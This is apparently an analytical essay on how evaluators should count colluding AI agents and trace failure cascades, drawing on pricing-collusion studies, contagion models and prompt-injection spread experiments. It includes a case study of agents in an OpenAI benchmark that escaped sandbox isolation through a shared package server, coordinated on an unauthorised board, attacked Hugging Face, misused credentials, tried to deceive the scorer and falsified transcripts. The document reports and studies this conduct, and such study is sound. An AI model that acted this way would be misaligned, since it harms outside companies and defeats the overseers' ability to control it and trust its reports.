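Anthropic describes the price matching without a back-channel as collusion, but this is weaker evidence of collusion than the explicit agreements are. The sellers all had the same wholesale cost, and competition can also push such sellers to a single price close to that cost. Anthropic does not report the prices or a forced price cut, either of which would help distinguish collusion from competition.

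Prices and profits need to be assessed separately, as the GPT-5.2 results show. Across the eight sessions, the average price was above the monopoly level. This is consistent with a later version of the paper by Fish and colleagues, which reports high prices with the same model. But average profit was only 1.14 times the competitive level, and the difference was not statistically significant. The agents fully matched a forced 10% price cut, so they would count as parties based on that response, but the evidence for joint gain is much weaker.

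Keppo and colleagues defend measuring outcomes, arguing that high prices harm consumers whatever the process behind them and that nobody can yet explain how a language model reaches its decisions. This is a good argument for monitoring prices, but it does not help identify which sellers are colluding. If the average price in a market of four sellers is 11% too high, all four might be charging 11% too much, or two might be charging 22% too much while the other two charge competitive prices. Tran and Yu's test also shows that an evaluator can learn how an agent responds without understanding its internal workings.

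Group results can hide differences between individual agents even when none of them is really competing. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that collusion among agents with ordinary prompts showed up only in the aggregate results, and that their individual prices were less stable. Agents with prompts optimised for profit priced more steadily and kept coordinating in unfamiliar markets. At least part of their strategy was in the prompts, so an operator could transfer that part to another market by copying a prompt.

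### Parisel's three conditions

Parisel's criterion concerns what agents could do with their permissions. A directed path in the influence graph must always connect the two agents, *U* and *V*. In the first two conditions, *U* must also "gate" *V*, meaning that *U* can approve or release access that *V* can use.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Authorisation composition | *U* gates *V*, and a path runs from *U* to *V* |
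| Decision manipulation | *U* gates *V*, and a path runs from *V* to *U* |
| Cross-domain exposure | A path runs from *U* to *V*, and they reach different domains that policy requires to stay separate |

In the invented company's example of decision manipulation, one agent requests a release and another decides whether to approve it. The first agent can also write to the queue of evidence that the second reads before deciding, so the first can influence the decision on its own request. Parisel flags the pair for review even if neither agent has done anything wrong.

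Under Parisel's third condition, an agent's reach includes the actions of every agent it has a path to. Suppose *U* has access to finance records and sends work to a relay, which passes it to *V* in engineering. Company policy requires finance and engineering to stay separate. The relay has no access to either domain, but its reach includes engineering because it has a path to *V*. The condition therefore applies to *U* and the relay as well as to *U* and *V*.

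The method is also unsuitable for counting colluders unless the evaluator reports pairs. Under Parisel's definition, any larger set that contains a flagged pair also counts as colluding. In the invented company, all ten agents therefore count as a colluding set, although only four belong to a flagged pair.

### One market with four sellers

Suppose four AI agents, W, X, Y and Z, sell the same product on a marketplace that forbids sellers to coordinate. They would each charge about $12 if they competed, but all four charge $15.

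- W proposes in a private chat that everyone hold the price at $15 and match any cut. It never matches a cut itself.
- X accepts the proposal and follows it.
- Y reads the proposal but does not reply. Its operator had already told it to charge 50% more than its cost of $10.
- Z is not in the chat. It copies the lowest price on the public board and has no information about whether its rivals are people or AI agents.

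W also approves requests for featured listings, which only Y has permission to use. Y reads W's decisions from a queue, and their influence potential is above the threshold, so the pair meets Parisel's first condition. No other pair meets any of the three conditions.

The evaluator now forces each seller in turn to charge $13.50 for a day. When another seller cuts its price, X and Z match the cut the next day, while W and Y stay at $15. Suppose this matching makes every cut unprofitable.

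| Criterion | Parties | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed or accepted the plan | W, X | 2 |
| Read the plan | W, X, Y | 3 |
| Enforces the price | X, Z | 2 |
| Gains from the high price | W, X, Y, Z | 4 |
| Meets one of Parisel's conditions | W, Y | 2 |

Three of these rows list two colluders, but the pair is different each time. A report of "two colluding agents" would therefore be hard to interpret without the agents' names and the criterion used. Combining criteria can also leave only one agent, which is too few for collusion. For example, only X both accepted the plan and enforces it.

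Y is the easiest of the doubtful cases. The evaluator can remove the proposal from Y's chat history and rerun the market. If Y still charges $15, the plan did not affect its price and Y is a bystander, although it benefits. Y might not be a bystander if its job were to report violations, because the plan might then depend on its silence. The evaluator could check whether Y reports similar plans by other sellers. If it does, its silence about this one would be suspicious.

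Suppose W's proposal had instead reached X through an agent that compiles a daily market digest. If the plan was hidden in ordinary text, the digest agent may have passed it on unknowingly, but a simple search of the log would still count the agent as a party because it sent a message containing the plan. To check, the evaluator can give the agent a digest with the hidden content removed and see whether it behaves differently. If it doesn't, the agent belongs on the interaction graph as a channel between W and X, but not on the list of colluders.

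Z is harder to classify, but it is a party under the conduct criterion. It has not communicated with anyone, so it has made no agreement, and like the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment, it does not know what its rivals are. Many honest shops also match their competitors' prices. But Z's matching helps make price cuts unprofitable, and Tran and Yu count such a response as enforcement whatever rule produces it. Reid and colleagues likewise use "colluding" to describe agents' behaviour and its effects, without implying intent.

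How an evaluator reports Z should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator investigating who broke the marketplace's rule against coordination should name W and X, because they exchanged the plan. If the goal is to lower prices in the marketplace, removing W may achieve little, since X and Z would still match every price cut.

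## Which agents belong to a cascade

An agent belongs to a cascade if it fails because another agent failed first, even if it agreed to nothing and gained nothing from the cascade. To decide which agents belong, an evaluator needs to know where the failure started, which way information travelled between each pair of connected agents, and when each contact took place.

Suppose agent P publishes a wrong exchange rate in a file at 9:00. By 10:00, four other agents have used the same wrong rate.

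| Agent | Contact | Uses the wrong rate | Could P's error be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Reads P's file at 9:10 | 9:15 | Yes |
| R | Reads Q's summary at 9:20 | 9:25 | Yes, through Q |
| S | Sends data to P but receives nothing back | 9:30 | No |
| T | Reads Q's summary once, at 9:05 | 9:40 | No, because Q had not yet read P's file |

At most three of the five agents belong to the cascade. An evaluator who ignored direction and time would count all five, because they are in one connected group. S and T may have taken the rate from the same outdated feed that misled P, which would make this partly a shared-source failure. Q could have used that feed too. Contact in the right order makes influence possible, but to show that it happened, the evaluator needs a relation-removal test, such as giving Q a correct copy of the file.

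An agent can also pass on an error without adopting it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim or depends on it. An agent that repeats the claim only to reject it does not count. This rule is sensible for counting failures, but the next agent could read the repeated claim and overlook the rejection. The agent that rejected the claim should then be included in the cascade's path as a carrier without being counted as a failure.

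### When one exposure is enough

Researchers who model spread on networks distinguish two kinds of contagion. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* defines simple contagion as spread in which every contact has the same independent chance of passing on the infection. This model suits a planted instruction that an agent may obey on first reading.

Epidemiologists summarise simple contagion with the reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes while almost everyone is still healthy. For agents it is roughly

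*R* = *k* × *p*

where *k* is the number of sound agents that a failed agent reaches and *p* is the chance that each of them fails as a result. If a failed agent reaches four others and each has a 20% chance of failing, *R* is 0.8. One failure then leads to 0.8 more on average, those lead to 0.64, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 failures including the original. If the chance is 30%, *R* is 1.2. The cascade can then keep growing until it runs short of sound agents, although it may still die out early by luck.

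Adding ties to the graph can widen a simple contagion but never shrink it. Suppose we toss a weighted coin for each tie in advance to decide whether it would transmit a failure. The cascade consists of every agent that the source can reach through transmitting ties. An extra tie gets its own toss and doesn't change the other results, so every agent that was in the cascade stays in it.

### When agents weigh their neighbours

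*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) proposes an explanation for why a small shock occasionally sets off a very large cascade. In the model, each agent fails permanently once the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches its own threshold. For AI agents, an agent's neighbours should be the agents whose output it receives, since an agent it only writes to cannot reassure or mislead it.

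This model suits a vote or a debate, in which an agent hears several opinions before choosing one. The table shows an agent with a limit of 0.3 under three definitions of a tie, next to a simple contagion in which each failed neighbour has a 20% chance of making the agent fail.

| What counts as a tie | Failed neighbours | Failed share | Limit of 0.3 | Simple contagion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | Fails | 20% chance of failing |
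| Messages, and a file from a sound agent | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | Holds | 20% chance of failing |
| Messages, that file, and one from a failed agent | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | Fails | 36% chance of failing |

In the threshold model, the agent does not fail if the fourth neighbour is counted, but it does fail if the fifth is counted too. In simple contagion, counting the fourth neighbour does not change the agent's risk of failure, and counting the fifth raises it.

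Watts called an agent vulnerable if a single failed neighbour is enough to make it fail. According to *Local cascades induced global contagion*, this is true when the agent's limit is no more than one divided by its number of neighbours. An agent with a limit of 0.3 is therefore vulnerable with up to three neighbours and stable with four or more. Versions of the model differ on whether an agent fails when the share of its neighbours that have failed exactly equals its limit. *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (2010) requires the share to exceed the limit, whereas the formula in *Efficient message passing for cascade size distributions* lets it equal the limit. An agent with a limit of 0.25 and one failed neighbour out of four fails only under the second rule.

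The same contrast appears in large populations. In the networks that *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) reviews, the boundary for both kinds of contagion is one divided by the average number of neighbours. With four neighbours each, a simple contagion spreads widely if its spreading rate is above 0.25, and a threshold cascade can spread widely if the agents' threshold is below 0.25. With ten neighbours, both boundaries drop to 0.1, so a weaker infection can spread but a threshold cascade needs agents with lower thresholds. Too few connections also stop a threshold cascade, because the network has no large connected group. *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* therefore places large cascades between two levels of connectivity.

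An evaluator who is unsure which ties exist can safely include the doubtful ones when modelling a simple contagion, because any error will overstate the spread. In a threshold model, including them can understate it. If the evaluator counts every available channel, an agent may appear to have ten sound neighbours that it never hears from, and the model will predict that the agent stays sound when it would fail.

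### Experiments that vary the graph

Researchers have studied how the communication graph affects language-model agents since at least 2024. That year, *NetSafe* examined the graph's effect on how far an attack spreads, and Huang and colleagues studied how well teams withstand faulty members. The review by Yang and colleagues cites both papers, along with two experiments from 2026, *From Spark to Fire* and *MESA*. In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues corrupted one message channel at a time to find out which channels matter most.

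| | Xie and colleagues, main test | Xie and colleagues, codeword test | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | Chain, star, mesh | Chain, chain with some return ties, star, mesh | Chain, ring, hub, hierarchy, hybrid, mesh, two random graphs |
| Agents | 3 or 4 | 5 | 5 to 7 |
| Injected | An outdated notice about a data source, in one agent's instructions | A meaningless codeword | False information in one channel's messages |
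| Measure of spread | Share of agents that rely on the notice | Share of agents that repeat the codeword exactly | Share of tasks that turn from right to wrong |
| What makes a tie | One agent's output enters another's context, by message or shared state | One agent can read another's messages | A message that the recipient uses before the team finishes |

In a star or hub, one central agent deals with all the others, and in a mesh every agent can read every other agent. It is uncertain how many agents Xie and colleagues used in their main test, because one table gives four for every team and another gives three for the mesh teams.

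The experiments tested two software frameworks for each of three graphs (chain, star and mesh). In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the false notice. In LangChain, a chain, 89% did on average. The error moved along the chains one step at a time, spread suddenly through the stars once the central agent had adopted it, and reached all the agents in the meshes within about three steps. Some teams of agents included a reviewer or a quality checker, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

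Agents in the study's chains spoke in a fixed order, but each could read the accumulated work of those before it, so these were not really chains by the study's own definition of a tie. Four agents in sequence have three ties if each reads only its predecessor's work, and six if each reads all the earlier work. In MetaGPT, the other chain framework, the reviewer reads the product requirements, the design and the code, so an error in the requirements can reach the reviewer without passing through the architect and the engineer.

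In the star networks, an error planted in the central agent produced an infection rate of 100% in both frameworks, while an error planted in a worker produced 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. Xie and colleagues conclude that LangGraph's supervisor acts as a barrier between workers. That may be right, but if these figures are shares of four agents, a single infected worker would make 25%. The lower averages would then mean that in many runs even the worker with the planted error didn't adopt it. LangGraph runs only the workers that the supervisor selects, so in some runs that worker may never have been selected.

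The wording of the error mattered at least as much as the graph. In a further test, Xie and colleagues inserted a malicious claim as a message and checked whether it reached the team's finished work. In LangChain, the claim did so in at most 3% of runs when stated plainly, but in 85–97% of runs, depending on the task, when presented as company policy or similar. With the same wording, the rate was 100% in LangGraph and 32–52% in CrewAI, although both form stars, so a team's star shape is not enough to predict how far an error will spread.

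Li and colleagues found large differences between graphs when agents held different information. In their customer-service tasks, one agent sees the order database, another sees the returns policy, and a supervisor decides whether to approve a refund. Corrupting a single channel turned a right decision into a wrong one about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in a mesh. In debates, where all agents see the same question and can correct one another, the rate was at most about 7% in every graph. All agents ran on fairly small open-weight models, so stronger models might produce different rates.

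A mesh was among the safest graphs in one study and quickly succumbed in the other, and much of the difference comes from how the errors were injected. In a five-agent mesh, each agent hears from four others, so corrupting one channel affects a quarter of the recipient's incoming channels. An agent with a limit of 0.3 would resist it. In a five-agent chain, the same corruption affects the recipient's only channel. Planting an error in an agent, as Xie and colleagues did, corrupts everything that agent sends, and in a mesh every other agent reads it.

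The 10% figure also understates the mesh's risk, because the mesh has 20 directed channels and the chain has only four. On an average task, an attacker could cause a wrong decision through about two of the mesh's channels (10% of 20) and 1.4 of the chain's (35% of 4). An attacker with access to one random channel would do better against the chain, but one who could choose among all the channels might find more that work in the mesh.

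### Proposed thresholds for a whole system

Xie and colleagues also propose a rule for predicting whether a small error will grow. It works like a reproduction number, with growth expected when

*β* × *ρ*(*A*) / *δ* > 1

Here *β* is the chance per round that one infected agent's output infects a given reader, and *δ* is the chance per round that an infected agent recovers. The spectral radius *ρ*(*A*) measures how strongly the graph multiplies infection over many rounds. For four agents, it is 3 in a mesh, about 1.7 in a two-way star and 0 in a one-way chain. In one mesh team, Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.26 and *δ* at 0.10, which gives a ratio of 7.8.

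The rule can underestimate or overestimate how far an error spreads. It never predicts growth in a one-way chain, because the chain's spectral radius is zero, but the five-agent chain in the codeword test reached 92% coverage. An error can reach every agent in a short chain without multiplying. When Xie and colleagues added software that checked claims before passing them on, *β* in the mesh team fell to 0.05 and the estimate of *δ* was zero. The rule still predicts growth with these values, although only 8–17% of agents had adopted the error by the end.

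Xie and colleagues' model also uses simple contagion throughout. Both versions they compared add up repeated exposures and ignore reassurance from sound agents, so the comparison does not test Watts's alternative. The model fits the codeword results closely, but with two parameters fitted to four averages for each graph. On logs from the attack experiments, the typical error was about 17 percentage points. Xie and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

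A broader proposal is the Emergent Systemic Risk Horizon, which Bisconti and colleagues introduced in December 2025. They define it as the boundary beyond which the collective behaviour of interacting models becomes unstable even if every individual model remains aligned. Its position depends on the pattern of communication, on how far people can follow the agents' reasoning, and on how far the agents' goals drift apart. They suggest four indicators:

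- Contagion velocity is the time an error takes to reach half the agents.
- Misalignment diffusion is the proportion of agents that adopt a risky behaviour.
- The intent-opacity rate is the fraction of outputs whose reasons nobody can reconstruct from the logs.
- Goal drift is the gap between the agents' initial objectives and their behaviour after long interaction.

Nobody can yet use the horizon to pass or fail a system. Bisconti and colleagues call the framework conceptual and leave experiments to later work. They do not give a threshold for any indicator, a formula for combining the indicators, or a numerical definition of "unstable". The idea is useful as a list of things to measure, and the first two indicators are easy to calculate from a log of which agent failed when.

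Even these two depend on how many participants the evaluator counts. Suppose an error starts in one agent, reaches three others after 2, 5 and 9 minutes, and then stops.

| Participants counted | Time to reach half | Final share affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 minutes | 100% |
| 6 | 5 minutes | 67% |
| 8 | 9 minutes | 50% |
| 10 | Never | 40% |

The cascade is the same in every row. An evaluator could make it look slow or harmless by including agents that the error could not reach.

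Xie and colleagues define a more testable boundary, false consensus, which a team reaches when the share of agents that have adopted an error stays above a chosen level for a set number of rounds. But that level is a policy choice, and the share still depends on which agents count as participants. With a level of 60%, the cascade in the table would be a false consensus among four or six participants but not among eight or ten.

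### Tracing a failure to a path

An evaluator has to reconstruct an error's path before claiming to know how it travelled. Yang and colleagues recommend a provenance graph, which records how the events in a run depended on one another. Its nodes are agents and events such as messages, memory operations and tool results. Its edges show whether one event supplied data to another, triggered it or delegated authority for it. The path should start at the first event that an attacker influenced and end at a harm that the evaluator has verified.

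Suppose agent R used the wrong exchange rate to pay a supplier. The path has five events.

1. P writes the rate to a file.
2. Q reads the file.
3. Q writes a summary.
4. R reads the summary.
5. R makes the payment.

If Q also told R to pay, the graph needs a delegation edge from Q's instruction to the payment to show where R's authority came from.

Building such a graph is hard when agents rewrite what they read. Xie and colleagues split each message into single claims and use a language model to compare each claim with those already confirmed. Their lineage graph records where every claim came from and which others support or contradict it. Evaluators can also build one afterwards from message logs. But in a test against human labels, the small model used for the comparisons was right on only 71% of claims, and a larger version on 83%. If errors were independent, the small model would get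 all three comparisons on a three-step path right about 36% of the time, and the larger one about 57%.

The evaluator still has to test the path by replay or ablation (removing a component). In one replay, the evaluator would correct the rate in Q's summary before R reads it. If R then pays the right amount in repeated trials, the summary affected the payment. The evaluator can then correct P's file but leave Q's summary wrong. If this also changes R's payment, R must depend on the file by some other route, perhaps by reading it directly.

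Li and colleagues use ablation to estimate how much a team relies on a channel during normal work. They either remove the channel or replace its messages with a placebo, which is empty filler that suits the sender's role. Adding the placebo results to a ranking based only on the graph improved it more than adding the removal results did. The share of successful attacks that began in the top fifth of channels rose by 19 percentage points with the placebo and by 14 with removal.

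With both methods, inspecting the top-ranked tenth of channels would have covered 34% of successful attacks in customer service, compared with 16% for a random choice. (A random tenth covers more than 10% because the number of channels is rounded up, so in a four-channel chain it means one channel, or a quarter.) These figures concern where an attack entered. Li and colleagues attribute all the later damage to the channel they corrupted, although the false information may have travelled on through several others. To find out which of those carried it, an evaluator could corrupt the first channel again and replace the messages on each later channel with filler, one channel at a time. If the attack fails only when the channel from the policy agent to the supervisor carries filler, the false information travelled through that channel.

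### Success per agent, per message and per run

Most readers see a cascade summarized as a single figure, the attack success rate. Thirteen of the 44 works that Yang and colleagues audited calculate one, but they count different events, so a rate of 60% in one benchmark may not be comparable to 60% in another. Yang and colleagues want researchers to state the unit and what counts as a success for each rate.

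Suppose an evaluator runs a team of six agents ten times. Each time, an attacker sends one agent an instruction to forward a message to the other five and email customer records to a stranger. The email goes out only if all six agents comply.

| Outcome | Runs | Messages with the instruction | Messages obeyed | Agents compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first agent refuses | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
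| The first agent complies and the others refuse | 4 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| All six comply, and the records leak | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 16 | 16 |

These ten runs support four different success rates.

| Unit and success event | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per run, at least one agent complies | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Per message, the recipient obeys | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Per agent, the agent complies | 16 of 60 | 27% |
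| Per run, the records leak | 2 of 10 | 20% |

The leak rate matters most for the customers, but it doesn't distinguish an attack that the first agent refused from one that compromised an agent and came close to spreading. An evaluator deciding where to add a safeguard would learn more from the results at each stage. The first agent complied in six of ten runs, and the attack then spread to the others in two of those six.

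Changes in the graph or the traffic also affect the rates differently. Adding four agents with no ties to the team would lower the rate per agent from 27% to 16% but would not change the other rates. If the first agent sent its message twice to each colleague in the four runs where they refused, the number of messages would rise from 40 to 60, and the rate per message would fall to 27% without any agent becoming safer.

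Two rates that are both calculated per run can also differ. Li and colleagues count only tasks that the team gets right without an attack, whereas Xie and colleagues count every task whose finished work contains the false claim. If a team normally gets 50 of 100 tasks right and an attack makes it get ten of those 50 wrong, Li and colleagues would report 20%. If the false claim appeared in the finished work for those ten tasks and for 30 others that the team would have got wrong anyway, Xie and colleagues would report 40% for the same attack.

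## One incident counted under several definitions

Real incidents raise the same counting problems as benchmark scores. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The number of connected agents was zero, about 700, about 1,200 or tens of thousands, depending on how an investigator defines a connection.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can exploit a given software weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and meant to isolate them from each other and from the public internet. But the agents installed software from the same internal package server, where some noticed traces of others. They began leaving each other messages there, and between 10 and 13 July hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

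Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had an impossible task. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its programs make the task impossible because the required weakness can't be exploited. Many agents hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the automated scorer worked.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and its security failures. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

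### Five definitions and their counts

| What counts as a connection | Who is included | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared channel | Agents that OpenAI meant to let communicate | 0 | Design of the test environment |
| Available channel | Agents that could use the shared package server | No published figure, but probably tens of thousands | Descriptions of the environment |
| Used channel | Agents that read or wrote on the main message board | About 1,200 | Text search of transcripts |
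| Joint action | Agents that took part in the attack or prepared for it | About 700 | AI classifier |
| Chain of assignment | Agents whose work traced back to one coordinator | 9 of 30 sampled | Assignments traced between agents |

The count of zero correctly describes the design. OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and supplied software through the internal server so that agents would not need the public internet. A diagram of this arrangement would connect every agent to the server but no agent to another agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accordingly describes the channels between the agents as unauthorised.

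Neither account gives the number of agents that could reach the server. Wijk and colleagues report "at least tens of thousands" of ExploitGym agents, and OpenAI withheld some of the exact figures as intellectual property. Other research runs could also use the server, so the full number may be higher. To leave messages on the main board, agents needed only the permissions for installing software, so a permission audit would have included all of them.

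### How the investigators identified board users

The figure of 1,200 comes from a simple search by OpenAI, which found 1,196 transcripts of ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July containing text that identified the main board. An internal research model produced 1,074 of these transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, produced the other 122. Each transcript records one agent's reasoning and actions, so the unit is the running instance, whereas counting by model would give two participants.

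Wijk and colleagues say that these agents participated on the board, but the search would also match the transcript of an agent that only read the messages. In the web version of the report, they chart each agent's history and use a separate colour for the time when it had read the board but not written on it. They do not give a total for agents that never wrote. Agents that only read the board matter for tracing how far a harmful instruction could have spread, but not for deciding who colluded.

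To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search for the run that wrote each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity. This is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since 99 out of 100 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 94.5% to 99.8%. The test also can't show how many agents are missing that read the board but never posted. Even among agents that posted, one that did so once was much less likely to appear in the sample than one that posted a thousand times.

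This check was necessary because an earlier sample had covered less than a third of the activity. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could trace only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face to an author in that set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and then supplied the larger set.

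Some agents communicated outside the main board. Agents in the same runs had started another board about five hours earlier, and others shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the package server during the period. Wijk and colleagues find this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. When OpenAI responded on 20 July, it disabled 311 areas of the server that agents had used for messages. An agent that used only one of the smaller boards would not be among the 1,200, and 5% of the messages could come from more or less than 5% of the agents.

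The observation window also limits the count. OpenAI erased the messages from an earlier board on 6 July, and the investigation stopped at 13 July, although agents continued to use the server. Wijk and colleagues noticed a later group that rediscovered the main board and adopted some of its conventions, but they did not investigate it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. None of the counts includes these agents, although they depended on the earlier ones.

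### Telling the agents apart

Agents on the board chose their own names, often based on their tasks. At first the investigators did not know whether each name referred to one agent. "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and they thought it was a stage in a project until their third visit, when they learned it was part of an agent's name. With the larger set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to the run that produced it. They concluded that a name usually belonged to one agent, with occasional cases of mistaken identity.

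The agents had the same difficulty. On 13 July, one accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody had wanted. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, but only 19 had published a key by the end of that day, and they signed 429 of about 63,000 messages.

A harder case arose when technical failures reset some runs to an earlier state during the week. The resets erased each agent's memory of what it had just done but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues count it as one agent because it has one transcript. In a study of how information survives a reset, it would count as two agents, like the coding agent and its successor.

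Using the board is also a much weaker connection than direct contact. The 1,200 agents make 719,400 pairs. A text rule identified 24,778 messages as replies to or from a particular agent. Even if each linked a different pair, they would cover about 3% of the pairs. The rule probably missed many such messages, but an evaluator should still draw the board as a single node, like the shared allowance of requests.

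### Who took part in the attack

The figure of 700 depends on a judgement about what each agent did. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and marked agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems or did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as looking for exposed login credentials. An agent counted even if it failed, left quickly or never accepted an assignment.

The participation rate varies widely with the comparison group.

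| Comparison group | Agents in the group | Share that took part |
|---|---|---|
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |
| All users of the main board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| All agents launched, if there were 20,000 | 20,000 | 3.5% |

The second group includes agents whose runs ended before the attack, so they could not have joined it. The first row is therefore the best guide to what an agent on the board was likely to do once the attack began. The last row, which uses an invented total, is closer to the risk that any one agent in such an evaluation attacks an outside company.

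The two models may also have behaved differently. Wijk and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, although it accounted for 10% of the transcripts that matched the search. If both figures are right, about 35 of its 122 agents took part, compared with about 665 of the research model's 1,074. The 5% estimate is rounded and the two models' agents may have run at different times, so this comparison needs checking before anyone concludes that one model is safer.

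Other criteria for membership would produce smaller groups. The investigators had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the labels carefully. Getting information about the scorer, or access to it, was a motive for 97 of them. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. A definition of collusion that required an assignment would exclude most of these agents, even though they were attacking the same company at the same time and sharing what they found.

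Individual agents were not always consistent. One agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher for access to a private dataset, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering. The first agent obeyed. The agent that objected had the same name as the one that had given the group Hugging Face credentials. Someone who searched only for objections might have counted it as a bystander.

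### What the AI classifiers could get wrong

Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so most of the sorting was done by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered some of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying but say they can't rule out that it misled them. They also found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. It also made ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

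Other searches suggest how large such errors might be. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. A search for agents that had falsified parts of their own transcripts found 96 but missed the founder of the main board, which had also done so. Counts also depended on how the question was worded. About 20% of agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts under a narrow reading, compared with about 50% in earlier searches with looser criteria.

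Wijk and colleagues publish no error rate for the search that produced the figure of 700. Suppose a tenth of the agents it marked did not take part, and it missed a tenth of the other 500. The correct number would then be 630 + 50 = 680. If it wrongly marked a fifth and missed nobody, the number would be 560. Hundreds of agents would have taken part in either case, but comparing 700 here with 650 in some later incident would mean very little. Having people read even 100 randomly chosen transcripts could provide a useful error rate, but each transcript is millions of tokens long, so this would take far longer than six days.

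### What 9 of 30 supports

One agent organised much of the work on the board before the attack. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, and it took over the founder's notes. It called itself PHASEONE followed by a second part that OpenAI has redacted. During its active periods it sent about 10% of all assignments, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 transcripts at random and found that nine of the agents had received an assignment that traced back to this coordinator.

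The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, shows how much uncertainty remains. For a sample share *p* among *n* agents, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.3, *n* = 30 and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is 17% to 48%. If the sample represents the 1,200 board users, between about 200 and 575 of them were downstream of the coordinator. This shows that the coordinator's influence extended beyond a small team, but the sample is too small to tell whether it reached a fifth of the agents or nearly half.

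The arithmetic is more certain than the population it applies to. The share cannot apply to all the agents OpenAI launched, because the investigators' transcripts came almost entirely from board users. If 360 agents were downstream of the coordinator, they would be 30% of the board's users but under 2% of the 20,000 agents launched. The investigators probably drew the sample from their final set of about 1,300 transcripts, because they did not know PHASEONE was an agent until their third visit. But a caption in the web version refers to 30 randomly selected "downstream agents". If the investigators chose the 30 from agents they already knew had received assignments, 9 of 30 would overestimate the share among board users.

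Agents did not necessarily carry out the assignments they received, and most of this coordinator's assignments concerned ways of deceiving the scorer. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. The 9 of 30 figure is therefore evidence about how work spread across the board. It does not show that removing the coordinator would have prevented 30% of the attack.

### Would isolated agents have done the same?

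Nobody ran the comparison that would answer this question, which is to repeat the evaluation with agents that had no way to reach each other. Wijk and colleagues could not have run it with the research model because OpenAI had withdrawn the model, even from its own researchers.

Wijk and colleagues nonetheless judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. The argument is strong for one of these, because an agent stops running when it submits its answer and so cannot learn how the scorer treats it. The agent can only leave something behind that informs other agents, and some agents did this at a risk to their own results. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that, without further experiments, it is hard to know how difficult the other milestones were.

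The timing also suggests influence. On the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face. Then one agent confirmed a way to read files from the company's servers, another posted a reproduction of it, and within hours the share had passed 90%. It is very unlikely that hundreds of agents changed direction independently on the same morning.

But most of the agents also ran on the same model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. During that training, agents had an unauthorised message board on the server. In May, an agent in training searched Hugging Face for a file it needed and tried to use a stranger's exposed access token, which suggests that an agent might have misused credentials without any help. The willingness to misuse credentials may therefore be inherited, in Yang and colleagues' sense, while contact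 between agents increased the scale and speed of the attack.

An investigator could easily confuse the two explanations, as the history of the board's mailboxes shows. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one and described the idea as new in its reasoning. The next day, a third agent inspected a mailbox that was seven minutes old and copied the design. The transcripts suggest that the first two agents invented the mailbox separately and only the third copied it, but from the messages alone it would look like one idea spreading.

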